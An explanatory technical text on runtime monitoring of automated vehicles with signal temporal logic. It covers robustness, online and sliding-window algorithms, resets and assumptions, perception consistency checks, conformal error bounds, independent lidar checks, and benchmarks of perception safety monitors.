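A verdict does not distinguish a car that missed the safe distance by ten centimetres from one that missed it by ten metres. Robustness does. Its sign gives the verdict and its size gives the margin. According to Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, Fainekos and Pappas first gave temporal logic such a measure, and Donzé and Maler adapted it to STL. The definition follows the grammar of the formula, with one rule for each form:

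- For an atomic proposition f(x) ≥ 0, the robustness is the value of f(x) at that moment.
- For ¬φ, it is the robustness of φ with the sign flipped.
- For φ₁ ∧ φ₂, it is the smaller of the two values.
- For φ₁ ∨ φ₂, it is the larger.
- For G_[a,b] φ, it is the minimum of φ's robustness over the interval.
- For F_[a,b] φ, it is the maximum over the interval.
- For φ₁ U_[a,b] φ₂, consider each moment t′ in the interval. Take the robustness of φ₂ at t′ or the lowest robustness of φ₁ before t′, whichever is smaller. The result is the maximum of these over all t′.

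The minimum suits "and" and "always" because such a statement is satisfied only as well as its least satisfied part, whereas "or" and "eventually" need only one satisfied part.

In the example, the obligation from second 2 has robustness max(−1, −3, −2, +1) = +1 if the car recovers and max(−1, −3, −2, −1) = −1 if it does not. The obligations from seconds 0 and 1 have robustness +5 and +2. The outer "always" takes the minimum over all obligations, so if the car does not recover, the whole requirement has robustness of at most −1.

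A trace satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. If the robustness is zero, the trace may satisfy or violate the formula. For example, when the gap equals the safe distance, "the gap is at least the safe distance" and its negation both have robustness 0, although only the first is true.

The size of the number gives limited information, because a maximum or minimum keeps one sample and discards the rest. If the margin at second 3 had been −30 metres instead of −3, the recovery at second 5 would still give +1. The number also does not show how close the car came to missing its deadline. Donzé and Maler therefore added time robustness, which measures how far one would have to shift a signal in time to change the verdict. Yamaguchi and colleagues also mention Akazaki's "averaged" temporal operators, which account for how much of an interval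 satisfies the formula.

#### Metres against kilometres per hour

Robustness is harder to interpret when a formula combines quantities with different units. Suppose a car's gap is 1 metre more than the safe distance and its speed is 2 km/h under the limit. The robustness of "safe gap and legal speed" is min(1, 2) = 1, which comes from the gap. If speed is measured in metres per second instead, the robustness is min(1, 0.56) = 0.56, which comes from the speed. The verdict is the same in both cases, because changing units never changes the sign of the robustness. But the size of the robustness, and which part of the rule appears most critical, depend on an arbitrary choice of units.

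Article 80 of the Chinese regulation requires a gap of 100 metres above 100 km/h and 50 metres at lower speeds. A car travelling at 101 km/h with a gap of 60 metres is 40 metres short, yet the robustness of the formula is −1, because robustness measures the smallest change that would make the car comply, which here is slowing down by 1 km/h.

Yamaguchi and colleagues address a similar case with an extension that separates a system's inputs from its outputs. In their example, a system must grant every request within five time units, and a signal counts as a request or a grant once it reaches 3. In one trace the robustness is −1, because lowering the request signal by 1 would have meant there was no request to grant. Their "output robustness" holds the input fixed and gives −2, because the grant signal fell 2 short of the threshold. If an engineer holds speed fixed in the same way, the car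 under Article 80 has a robustness of −40 metres.

This works when one variable clearly caused the violation. Otherwise, engineers can divide each margin by a scale, say 10 metres for distance and 5 km/h for speed, before combining them. The numbers then have no unit, but the scales determine which violation looks worse, so they need a justification.

### The online algorithm

The simplest way to monitor a growing trace is to store all of it and recompute the robustness from the beginning at each sample. Memory use and computing time per sample then grow for as long as the car drives. Deshmukh and colleagues, from Toyota and the University of California, Berkeley, avoid this growth with an algorithm that keeps intermediate results.

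The algorithm first computes the formula's time horizon, which is how far into the future the formula extends. An atomic proposition has horizon 0, and each temporal operator adds the upper end of its interval. The inner part of the van formula, F_[0,3](gap ≥ safe distance), has a horizon of three seconds, so at one sample per second the buffer holds four samples, counting both ends. The stricter version F_[0,3] G_[0,5](gap ≥ safe distance), which requires the restored gap to last, has a horizon of eight seconds. At 85 samples per second, its buffer holds 681 samples.

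The second step handles samples that have not arrived yet. Each missing value gets the widest range it could have. Suppose the margin always lies between −60 and +100 metres. The algorithm applies the rules for robustness twice, once to the lower ends of the ranges and once to the upper ends, and obtains an interval that must contain the final value. The interval narrows as data arrive:

| Second | Margin | Obligation from second 2 | Whole requirement |
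|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | −60 to +100 | −60 to +100 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 to +100 | −60 to +100 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 to +100 | −60 to +5 |
| 4 | −2 | −1 to +100 | −60 to +2 |
| 5, recovery | +1 | +1 | −60 to +1 |
| 5, no recovery | −1 | −1 | −60 to −1 |

At second 4, the monitor can determine only that the final value of the obligation from second 2 will be at least −1, because including another value cannot lower a maximum. The formula is satisfied if the lower end of the interval of possible values is positive, violated if the upper end is negative, and undecided if the interval lies on both sides of zero. The lower end for the whole requirement stays at −60 throughout the drive, because the worst possible value could still occur later.

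#### Sliding windows

The third step is to compute the maximum over the last four samples without comparing all four every time. Deshmukh and colleagues use a method by Lemire that keeps a list of only the samples that could still be the maximum of some window. When a new sample arrives, the algorithm removes samples that are too old from the front of the list. It then removes from the back every sample that is no larger than the new one, because the new one will stay in the window longer. The first entry is always the maximum.

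At second 3 the list is +5, +2, −1, −3, and its first entry is the robustness of the obligation from second 0. At second 4 the +5 expires and the new sample, −2, replaces the −3, leaving +2, −1, −2. If +1 arrives at second 5, the +2 expires and the new sample replaces the other entries, leaving only +1, which is the robustness of the obligation from second 2. For minima, the algorithm reverses the comparison. Incomplete windows need two such lists, one for the lower bounds and one for the upper.

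Each sample enters a list once and leaves it once, so the work per sample is constant on average, however long the window is. *SENTIL* reports time proportional to n and memory proportional to m for a trace of n samples whose longest window contains m. It also checks the correctness of the sliding-window method with the proof assistant Lean 4. However, a single large sample can empty a long list in one step, and a monitor with a hard deadline has to meet it even on its slowest step.

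The outer "always" has no time limit, but the monitor needs to store only one extra number for it, the lowest robustness among the obligations already settled. Deshmukh and colleagues prove that bounded memory is enough for several common patterns without time limits, as long as the subformulas inside them have finite horizons and some minimum time separates samples.

For one of these patterns, "always eventually", the computed value is that of the latest sample, so the algorithm needs no history. This value is correct for a trace that ends now, but it does not show whether the requirement holds over an unlimited trace, which fits Bollig's classification of G F p as not monitorable.

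Deshmukh and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulations of industrial car models and in an automatic grading system for an online course. It stopped a simulation as soon as the verdict was certain. Simulations typically took hours, and in most experiments stopping early cut that time by 10% to 20%, while the monitoring itself added less than 1%.

### Waiting for the future or looking at the past

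There is a simpler design that gives up the intervals. The monitor waits until the horizon has passed and then evaluates a formula that refers only to the past. Yamaguchi and colleagues call the rewriting "pastification". The inner part of the van formula becomes

O_[3,3](gap < safe distance) → O_[0,3](gap ≥ safe distance)

where O, as before, means "at some moment in the past". If the gap was too short exactly three seconds ago, then it must have been long enough at some moment since. Evaluated at second 5, this gives the robustness of the obligation from second 2, the same +1 or −1.

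The rewriting cannot produce an earlier verdict on this obligation, because the fourth sample does not exist before second 5. It does simplify the monitor, since each new sample produces one number instead of a set of open intervals. The disadvantage is that the rewritten monitor reports early violations late. For example, a rule may require a waiting car to stand still for five seconds once a pedestrian steps onto a crossing. If the car moves after one second, an interval monitor reports the violation at once, while the rewritten monitor reports it four seconds later.

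A rule written in the past tense from the start has no delay. The formula with the exception for cut-ins depends only on whether a vehicle has cut in during the last three seconds and whether the gap is long enough now, and both are known at every sample. Engineers should therefore prefer such formulations for a monitor that has to intervene, where they express the same intention.

### Reporting the second violation

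Because final verdicts are permanent, a monitor for an "always" requirement is of little use after the first violation. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vehicle that must keep its speed below 10 for 100 time units. The vehicle exceeds the limit at time 20, and by time 30 the upper bound on robustness has dropped to −5. The vehicle is back under the limit at time 35 and exceeds it again from 40 to 45, but the bound stays at −5, so the monitor reports neither the recovery nor the second violation.

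One remedy is to drop the outer "always" and report a separate verdict for each obligation. But a single long shortfall then produces violations at several samples. If the gap is too short from second 2 to second 9, the obligations from seconds 2 through 6 all fail, although the car made only one mistake.

Another option is to reset the monitor. Zhang and colleagues compare their own method with an earlier monitor that discards the previous signal and restarts after a violation. The earlier monitor detects both speeding episodes, but it does not show that the speed was already falling before the first one ended. Discarding the signal also causes errors when a rule refers to the past. Suppose a van cuts in at second 10 and the monitor restarts at second 11 because of an earlier violation. The record of the cut-in is gone, so the exception no longer applies, and the monitor counts the gap as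 a violation by the car even though the van created it.

In *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets*, Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta proposed a reset that avoids this error. Their monitor takes a reset signal as an extra input. When the signal arrives, the monitor evaluates the formula from that moment onwards but keeps what it has derived from earlier samples. Tian calls this a soft reset, as opposed to a hard reset, which restarts the monitor. After a soft reset at second 11, the cut-in at second 10 still counts.

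Zhang and colleagues take a third approach, which needs no resets. For every sample, their causation monitor computes how far that sample is from contributing to a violation. The value rises again when the car slows down and drops below zero at the next violation, and its minimum over time equals the classic upper bound. They timed the monitors on a 1.4 GHz Intel Core i5, using a Toyota engine model. One requirement, which has the same form as the van formula, was that the fuel mixture must recover within a time limit whenever it deviates too far. Here the classic monitor took 42 milliseconds per run, the resetting monitor 46 and the causation monitor 81. Each run, including the simulation, took about a second, so even the slowest monitor added little time.

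### Monitoring with assumptions

The soft reset belongs to a broader approach, assumption-based runtime verification. An ordinary monitor treats every continuation of the trace as possible, including some that physics rules out. Suppose the car and the van are travelling at the same speed, the margin is −30 metres, and one second remains. Braking at 8 metres per second squared for that second lengthens the gap by 4 metres and shortens a two-second safe distance by 16. The margin can grow by only 20 metres, so the car will miss the deadline unless the van accelerates. A monitor that assumes these limits can report the violation a second early.

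Tian's monitors receive a model of the system together with the formula. As samples arrive, the monitor keeps two sets of model states that fit them. States in the first set could still lead to satisfaction, and states in the second could still lead to violation. If neither set is empty, the verdict is undecided. If only the first is empty, the verdict is "violated" under the assumptions, and if only the second is empty, it is "satisfied" under the assumptions. If both are empty, the samples contradict the model, and the monitor reports a fourth verdict, "out of model". This would happen if the van accelerated after all and the margin jumped by more than the model allows.

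Assumptions can also make an otherwise unmonitorable formula monitorable, and they can replace missing signals. If the model links a variable the monitor cannot read to one it can, the monitor can infer the first from the second.

Tian's example of a reset shows how assumptions and history interact. The requirement is that an event never happens, and the assumption is that it happens at most once. When the event occurs, the monitor reports a violation. After a soft reset it reports "satisfied", because the one occurrence the assumption allows has already happened. If the event occurs again, the monitor reports "out of model".

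Tian shows that monitoring under assumptions is in general as computationally complex as model checking, which is hard to apply to large systems. For models with finitely many states, a tool can do most of the computation in advance and generate a small program for the vehicle. But a model with continuous speeds and distances has infinitely many states, and Tian's formulas are in LTL, which cannot express durations. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) extends the approach to time limits, and assumptions led to earlier verdicts in its experiments. It leaves better scaling and real-world tests to future work. For a car, a few simple physical limits are probably more practical at present than a full model.

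### Measured speeds

Ordinary STL monitoring takes little enough computation to run in a car. RTAMT, the open-source library that Yamaguchi and colleagues describe, turns formulas into monitors for the Robot Operating System, a common framework for robot software, and for the simulation program Simulink. They measured its speed on a desktop computer with a 3.7 GHz Intel i9-10900K processor. The slowest variant, written in Python and accepting samples at irregular times, took about half a millisecond per sample. A C++ version was about ten times faster than the Python one in their online tests, which used windows of up to a million time steps.

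The library also monitored a simulated household robot from Toyota, with one formula for the whole robot and one each for perception, planning and control. When the planner was sabotaged, its formula failed first. Then the robot hit a desk, and the formula for the whole robot failed too. Monitoring the parts separately pointed to the planner as the cause.

The two-hour road trial in *SENTIL* is a harder test, because the monitor ran on a Raspberry Pi 4, which costs about $55 and draws less than 4 watts. Samples arrived 85 times per second, so the monitor had 11.76 milliseconds to check all 60 requirements before the next one. It took 9.57 milliseconds on average and 11.09 at worst, so it met every deadline over 87 kilometres of urban and highway driving. Memory use stayed at 12.3 megabytes throughout.

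The slowest cycle had time left for perhaps four more requirements, at about 0.16 milliseconds each. But the monitor checked the requirements one after another on a four-core processor, so a parallel version could probably handle more. Some of the 60 requirements were probabilistic, such as a limit on the chance of a collision in the next few seconds. These need many calculations per sample and may account for much of the load.

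The monitor reported 23 violations during the drive. In three of them, the estimated probability of avoiding a collision fell below the required level in dense merging traffic. *SENTIL* does not state how many of the 23 a human reviewer confirmed.

*SENTIL* also reports that RTAMT would need 47 milliseconds for a comparable load on the same small computer, about four times the available time. It gives the same figure for RTAMT in a driving simulation, although the simulations ran on a large server, so this comparison deserves some caution. In more detailed benchmarks on recorded signals, with five formulas and 100,000 samples, SENTIL took 8 to 17 milliseconds and RTAMT took 280 to 941. Even RTAMT therefore needed less than a hundredth of a millisecond per sample, which would be fast enough for a handful of ordinary STL requirements in a car.

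### Between the samples

Even a fast monitor receives no data between samples. Deshmukh and colleagues treat each value as constant until the next one arrives, and RTAMT does the same when samples come at irregular times. This assumption makes the recovery in the example look safer than it was. If the margin changed evenly between samples, it fell below zero two thirds of the way from second 1 to second 2 and rose above zero again two thirds of the way from second 4 to second 5. The gap was then too short for exactly three seconds, and the robustness of the continuous signal is 0 instead of +1. Had the car recovered a tenth of a second later, it would have broken the rule, but the monitor would still have reported a positive number.

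A reported violation can also be a false alarm. With margins of −2 and −1 at seconds 4 and 5, the gap may have been long enough for an instant in between.

A limit on how fast the signal can change also limits the error. Every moment is within half a sampling interval of the nearest sample. If the margin changes by at most 20 metres per second, it can therefore differ from the nearest sample by up to 10 metres at one sample per second, but by at most 12 centimetres at 85 samples per second. If the gap exceeds the safe distance by more than 12 centimetres at every sample, it is also long enough between samples.

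Engineers can build this reserve into the formula by requiring slightly more distance or allowing slightly less time. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, with this adjustment, verdicts on evenly spaced samples preserve important properties of the continuous signal. The reserve must cover the longest interval that actually occurs between samples. If the connection to the sensors drops for half a second, the possible error grows from 12 centimetres to 5 metres, so the monitor should check the time stamps as well as the values.

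## Monitoring when the car's perception may be wrong

The monitor that followed the van received a margin with every sample and treated it as correct. In a real car, the margin depends on the list of objects that perception produces, and *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026) points out that the core driving functions rely on this list too. If the van is missing from it, the planner does not brake, and the monitor does not report the missing braking. The trace contains no vehicle ahead, so no gap can be too short, and the requirement counts as satisfied until the collision.

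### A gap that is two metres off

Smaller errors are less dramatic. In the example, the gap became too short at second 2, the margins at seconds 2 to 4 were −1, −3 and −2 metres, and everything depended on second 5. Suppose the earlier samples are exact but the gap measured at second 5 may be wrong by 2 metres. Perception and verdict can then be right or wrong in every combination:

| Perception | True margin | Measured margin | Verdict | Is the verdict right? |
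|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | +1 | +1 | satisfied | yes |
| wrong | +1 | +3 | satisfied | yes |
| wrong | −1 | +1 | satisfied | no, the monitor misses a violation |
| wrong | +1 | −1 | violated | no, this is a false alarm |
| right | +1 | +1 | satisfied | no, if the gap was too short for 3.1 seconds and the samples did not show it |

An error of 2 metres can change the verdict only if the true margin is within 2 metres of zero. This is also true of long formulas, because their robustness is computed by taking minimums and maximums, which cannot enlarge an error. If every margin in the trace is off by at most 2 metres, the robustness of the whole formula is too. Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) build their method on this property in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*.

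Correcting for measurement error does not help when perception misses a van altogether, because there is no measurement to correct. Engineers therefore need one set of methods for inaccurate measurements and another for objects that perception has missed or misidentified.

### Checking perception for consistency

At run time, the monitor has no ground truth, meaning no reliable record of what is actually on the road, but some perception outputs are still suspicious. If the perception system detects a pedestrian in one camera frame but not in the next, and nothing is blocking the view of her, the system has probably missed her in the second frame.

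STL is poorly suited to such rules. It works with a fixed set of signals, while the number of objects changes from frame to frame, and STL cannot compare objects in different frames (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021, *PerceMon*). Timed quality temporal logic (TQTL), which Dokhanchi and colleagues introduced in 2018, removes both limits. It adds "for every object p in this frame" (∀p) and "there is an object q in this frame" (∃q). It can also store the time x at which it picked out an object, and look up the object's class, C(p), and the detector's confidence in that class, P(p).

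TQTL cannot express that one object covers another. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) therefore extends it to spatio-temporal perception logic (STPL). STPL treats an object's bounding box, the rectangle that the detector draws around it, as a set of points. Formulas can refer to the intersection, union or area of these sets, in images or in three dimensions. For example, a formula can require that every three-dimensional box contain at least one lidar point.

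#### The vanishing pedestrian

Two of their formulas, slightly simplified and combined, give the rule that a confidently detected pedestrian must not vanish within a second unless something hides her:

G ∀p@x ( C(p) = pedestrian ∧ P(p) > 0.8 ∧ p is far from the image edge → G( τ − x ≤ 1 → visible(p) ∨ occluded(p) ) )

Here @x stores the time of the frame in which the monitor picked out p, and τ is the current time, so τ − x ≤ 1 limits the rule to one second. The condition about the image edge excludes people who simply walk out of view. The two remaining terms are:

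- visible(p) = ∃q ( q = p ∧ C(q) = pedestrian ∧ P(q) > 0.7 )
- occluded(p) = ∃r ( r ≠ p ∧ the box of r now overlaps the box that p had at time x )

Suppose the camera takes ten frames per second and pedestrian number 7 appears with a confidence of 0.86. She is still there in the next three frames but missing from the fourth. The rule is satisfied if a bus now covers the place where she stood. Otherwise, the monitor reports a violation 0.4 seconds after the first frame. The rule is lenient because flat boxes have no depth, so a bus behind her would also satisfy it.

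A violation shows that the frames contradict each other but not which of them is wrong. The detector may have lost a real pedestrian, or it may have mistaken a signpost for one and then corrected itself. The tracker, the program that numbers the objects, can also cause a false alarm. If it renumbers pedestrian 7 as 9, the formula is violated as if she had vanished. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest instead accepting any object of the same class whose box overlaps the old one, which works if the frame rate is high enough.

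The bigger weakness is that these rules miss consistent errors. If the detector never finds a pedestrian, or mistakes one for a lamp post in every frame, its output violates no rule. Hekmatnejad and colleagues give an example with six frames from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. The label of object 2 changed from cyclist to pedestrian and back, breaking a rule that objects must keep their class. Yet the frames satisfied the original rule about pedestrians detected with high confidence, because no pedestrian in them had a confidence above 0.8. A lower threshold would apply the rule to more pedestrians but probably also cause more false alarms.

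#### What the tools found and how long they took

Hekmatnejad and colleagues ran their occlusion formula on the object labels supplied with KITTI's 21 tracking sequences and found inconsistent labels in 17 of them. In one sequence of 390 images, the tool took less than two seconds to find three frames in which a car's "largely occluded" label was inconsistent with the other labels. Finding these inconsistencies is useful because developers train and test perception software on such labels, but the result does not show how often that software makes mistakes in a moving car.

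The occlusion formula compares up to three objects at a time, so in theory the computing time grows with the cube of the number of objects. On a laptop, checking 25 frames took 0.06 seconds with at most 5 objects per frame and 20 seconds with at most 40. At 25 frames per second, those frames cover one second of driving, so this implementation would be much too slow to run in real time on a busy street. A simple rule that checks each object separately took 0.008 seconds for 200 frames.

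These times are for recorded data, whereas PerceMon is designed to run while the car is driving. It stores only as many frames as the formula needs. Balakrishnan and colleagues connected it to the driving simulator CARLA, the widely used object detector YOLO and a tracker. They simulated situations in which detectors often fail, such as a cyclist crossing a dark road and a half-hidden pedestrian stepping out. One rule required an object's boxes in consecutive frames to overlap by more than 30%. Checking it took about 7 microseconds per frame with two objects, 23 with five and 630 with ten. These times are well within the 40 milliseconds between frames at 25 frames per second, but the steep rise from five objects to ten makes it risky to extrapolate to a crowded junction.

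The experiment measured only computing time, not how many perception errors the monitor caught or how often it raised a false alarm. One of its rules requires every confidently detected object away from the image edge to have been present in the previous frame. With this rule, the monitor catches a pedestrian whose detection flickers when she reappears, but misses one who disappears for good. The formula for the vanishing pedestrian covers this case because it checks the frames after the last one in which she was visible.

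### Carrying the error into the verdict

For objects that perception does find, the monitor can account for measurement error, most simply by replacing each value with an interval that contains the true one. Baird, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Signal Temporal Logic from Natural Inclusion Functions*, compute robustness from such intervals with very little extra computing time. If all four margins in the example may be wrong by 2 metres, the measured values −1, −3, −2 and +1 become the intervals −3 to +1, −5 to −1, −4 to 0 and −1 to +3. Taking the maximum of the lower ends and the maximum of the upper ends gives a robustness of −1 to +3. If the last measured value is −1 instead, the result is −3 to +1.

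Both intervals include zero, so the verdict is undecided whether or not the car appears to have recovered. In the previous section, "undecided" meant that the monitor was waiting for more samples. Here all the samples have arrived, but the sensors are not accurate enough to settle the verdict. *pacSTL* (2025) also describes this third verdict. Engineers have to decide how the car should respond to it. Treating it as a violation leads to more false alarms, and treating it as satisfied leads to more missed violations.

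The method assumes that the error never exceeds its bound. If fog increases the error to 5 metres, the monitor can give a firm verdict that is wrong. A bound wide enough for all weather, say 10 metres, would leave most merges undecided.

#### Probabilities

A probability is less rigid than a fixed bound. Suppose each of ten samples shows a sufficient gap with 99% probability. If the errors are independent, the probability that the gap was sufficient in all ten is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If a single miscalibrated sensor causes all the errors, they occur together and the probability is 99%. So besides a probability for each atomic proposition, the monitor needs information about how the errors are related. Without it, the monitor has to assume the worst case, in which the ten 1% chances of error add up to 10%.

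The individual probabilities also have to be right. Neural networks supply a confidence score with each detection, but Ferreira and colleagues warn in their survey that a network can be wrong with high confidence and that its raw scores are not suitable for detecting failures. A score of 0.86 for "pedestrian" can be treated as a probability of 86% only if someone has checked that about 86% of detections with that score are pedestrians.

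#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction derives an error bound from past data without assuming anything about how the network works or how its errors are distributed. Suppose engineers have 99 calibration drives in which they know the true values. They pick a random moment in each drive, record how far perception overestimated the robustness at that moment, counting underestimates as zero, and sort the 99 errors by size. If a new drive comes from the same conditions, the error at a random moment in it is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so there is a 90% probability that it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error.

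If that error is 2 metres, the monitor subtracts 2 metres from every estimate. An estimated robustness of +3 then gives a lower bound of +1, so the monitor certifies the requirement as satisfied. An estimate of +1 gives a lower bound of −1, so the monitor does not certify it. In general, for n drives and a permitted error probability α, the correction is the calibration error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

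Hoxha and colleagues apply this to requirements about the recent past and compare two monitors that read images. One estimates the margins in each frame and then combines them over time. The other directly estimates the result for a whole time window, such as the smallest margin in front during the last 16 steps. The second estimate is harder to learn, but its correction does not have to account for the worst error in a long series of frames.

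In a simulated crossing with a robot and three pedestrians, the robot always kept enough distance in front. For the 16-step window, the direct monitor certified this 87% of the time and the frame-by-frame monitor 60%. A simpler baseline, which added up the error probabilities of all the samples, certified it 36% of the time.

Hoxha and colleagues also used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains recorded movements of real road users. They drew these movements as small bird's-eye images and gave the monitors those instead of camera footage, so the test did not cover a camera failing to detect someone. With 1,066 scenarios for calibration and 567 for testing, the bounds held at least 90% of the time for every requirement, as promised.

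The results for individual requirements are less reassuring. One safety requirement was satisfied at 96% of moments. The direct monitor certified 85% of all moments as safe, and 98.5% of these certificates were correct. But it also certified 32% of the unsafe moments as safe, while the frame-by-frame monitor certified 10% of them. The guarantee permits this because it allows errors at 10% of all moments, and only 4% were unsafe. A monitor could therefore be wrong about every unsafe moment and still meet the guarantee.

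Hoxha and colleagues also calibrated the monitors more strictly, so that the bound holds at every moment of a drive in 90% of drives. Neither monitor certified any unsafe moment as safe, but the direct monitor now certified only 52% of moments for the same requirement. For a combination of three requirements, which was satisfied 34% of the time, both monitors certified almost nothing, so a car that slowed down whenever it lacked a certificate would be slow most of the time.

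#### When conditions change

The 90% guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that swapping the new drive with one of the calibration drives would not change the probabilities. Hoxha and colleagues ensured this by drawing the calibration drives and the new drives at random from the same part of the dataset. A car company cannot do the same, because it calibrates on past drives and applies the result to future ones, perhaps in another city or after a software update. Wang, Li and colleagues say that real-world settings frequently violate the assumption (*Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, 2026). They give more weight to calibration data that resemble the new conditions, which requires some data from those conditions.

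*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes a limit ε on how much the new conditions differ from the old ones. One measure of that difference it allows is the total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event. If this distance is at most 0.05, a bound calibrated at 95% still holds with at least 90% probability. If it is 0.10, the engineers would have to calibrate at 100% to keep the 90% guarantee, and no finite number of drives can support that. A first snowfall could well change conditions by more than any ε that still leaves a useful bound. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that ε is often not exactly known in practice, and they tested the method on simulated drone swarms, not cars.

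*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* also uses conformal calibration. In its logic, a proposition counts as true when a network's learned representation of the current scene is similar enough to a reference, and calibration helps set the threshold. The verdicts agreed well with the ground truth in robot manipulation tasks, which are much more uniform than street traffic.

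### Separate sensors

None of these corrections can recover a van that perception missed, so the monitor needs information from another source to detect it. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) argues that avoiding a collision requires only the distance to the obstacle, within a known error, and a line on the road that the car must not cross. The car doesn't need the obstacle's class or exact dimensions to stop in time, though they help it drive well.

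A lidar can provide this information through a conventional algorithm, which engineers can analyse, instead of a neural network. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), one such algorithm is guaranteed to detect any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. If k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres, an obstacle half a metre high is certain to be detected only within 30 metres. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared can stop in that distance from about 58 km/h, so this is its highest provably safe speed for such obstacles. At 108 km/h, the car needs 90 metres to stop, and detection at that distance is guaranteed only for obstacles at least 1.1 metres high.

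*Perception Simplex* (2022) runs such a lidar detector alongside Apollo 5.0, Baidu's driving software. Apollo drives as usual until the detector finds an obstacle that Apollo has missed and that the car might hit. The safety layer then takes over. It would stop the car for a missed van, but a full stop is the only action it can take, and it checks for obstacles without identifying them.

That last restriction is hard to remove. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an emergency brake that should stop for a pedestrian but slow only slightly for a moving vehicle. It cannot distinguish the two from laser distances alone, and stopping for everything would make the car nearly useless. *Perception Simplex* avoids part of this problem by intervening only when Apollo has missed the obstacle.

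#### Why failures coincide

If a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian in one encounter in a million. If instead all the misses happen in heavy rain, which affects 1% of encounters, and each sensor then misses one pedestrian in ten, each still misses one in 1,000 overall. But both miss the same pedestrian in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of encounters, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often. The rain alone causes this increase, since the calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently while it is raining.

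Sensors can also share a weakness when the same software processes their data. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, even though different sensors had detected her. According to Hekmatnejad and colleagues, the perception system did not classify her consistently, so the car could not predict her path. More sensors feeding the same classifier might not have helped, but a lidar check that ignores an object's class would at least not have depended on that classifier.

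Gaps in training data are another common cause. A pedestrian detector trained on summer data may fail to detect people in winter coats. Ferreira and colleagues note that backup sensors do not solve this kind of problem. Images from a second camera would still go to a network with the same gap in its training.

Lidar can also miss a car. Hekmatnejad and colleagues show two consecutive frames from nuScenes, another public dataset. In the first, a car is visible in the camera image but has no lidar points, so it is missing from the labelled lidar data. Its appearance in the second frame violates a rule that an approaching car must also have been present in the previous frame. A monitor that compared camera and lidar directly could have reported the disagreement in the first frame, though it could not have determined which sensor was right.

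### How often perception monitors are wrong

Where no independent source exists, as is usual for an object's class, many researchers use the training data as the reference. Their monitors raise an alarm when an image looks unlike any in that data. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) tested three such monitors on 79 datasets. One examined the input image, one the network's internal values and one its output confidence.

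The classifier had learned German traffic signs. In two of the tests, it also received either Belgian signs or German signs covered in simulated heavy snow, and the monitors were supposed to flag these unfamiliar images:

| What the monitor examines | False alarms, Belgian signs | Misses, Belgian signs | False alarms, snow | Misses, snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | 50% | 49% | 0% | 29% |
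| Internal values | 61% | 11% | 83% | 16% |
| Output confidence | 99% | 0% | 85% | 2% |

A monitor that ignores the image and raises an alarm at random 70% of the time has 70% false alarms and 30% misses. The two rates add up to 100% whatever the alarm rate. Two of the monitors did no better than random on the Belgian signs. The one that examined output confidence missed nothing because it flagged almost every image. The input monitor did well in snow but had 93% false alarms in simulated fog. Ferreira and colleagues concluded that, over all datasets, the monitors were no more accurate than a random one.

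The monitors also made results worse on ordinary German signs. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the classifier alone scored 0.96. When a monitor could overrule it, the score fell to between 0.50 and 0.64, because the monitor rejected so many correct answers. The experiment is old, and its classifier was a very small network. Ferreira and colleagues also set the alarm thresholds without using any unfamiliar images, which is realistic but makes the task harder. The results are therefore weak evidence about current monitors. The 2026 results on Waymo's data are better evidence, although they come from a different kind of monitor.

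As the benchmark showed, familiarity alone does not determine whether an image is safe. The later survey by Ferreira's group recommends judging monitors by whether they detect wrong predictions, not unusual images. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, train a monitor with this in mind. They add haze and blur to pictures of road signs in many combinations and measure the sign classifier's accuracy for each. The monitor then learns to predict that accuracy from the image alone.

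In their example, the car drives normally if the expected accuracy is above 70%. Between 40% and 70%, it limits its speed to give it more time to collect images of each sign. Below 40%, it stops or hands over to a human. The monitor needs no ground truth on the road, but it learns only from the kinds of degradation the engineers thought to simulate, so a sticker on a sign in clear weather would probably not lower its estimate.

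## Predicting violations and intervening

In *Predictive Varanus*, Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro (2026) say the main limitation of runtime verification is that a monitor usually detects a violation only after the bad event has happened. Reporting a collision at the moment of contact is acceptable if the monitor only keeps a record, but a monitor that intervenes must act early enough for the brakes to work.

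Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. With plausible values for each stage, the time budget looks like this:

| Stage | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Perception confirms the pedestrian | 0.2 s | 2.8 m |
| Monitor and planner decide to brake | 0.1 s | 1.4 m |
| Brakes build up force | 0.2 s | 2.8 m |
| Car brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s² | 2.3 s | 16 m |
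| Total | 2.8 s | 23 m |

If the requirement is "keep at least 2 metres from every pedestrian", an ordinary monitor reports the violation 2 metres before impact, when 0.14 seconds remain. If the delay is smaller and the stopping process starts 18 metres from the pedestrian instead of 23, the car still hits them at 28 km/h.

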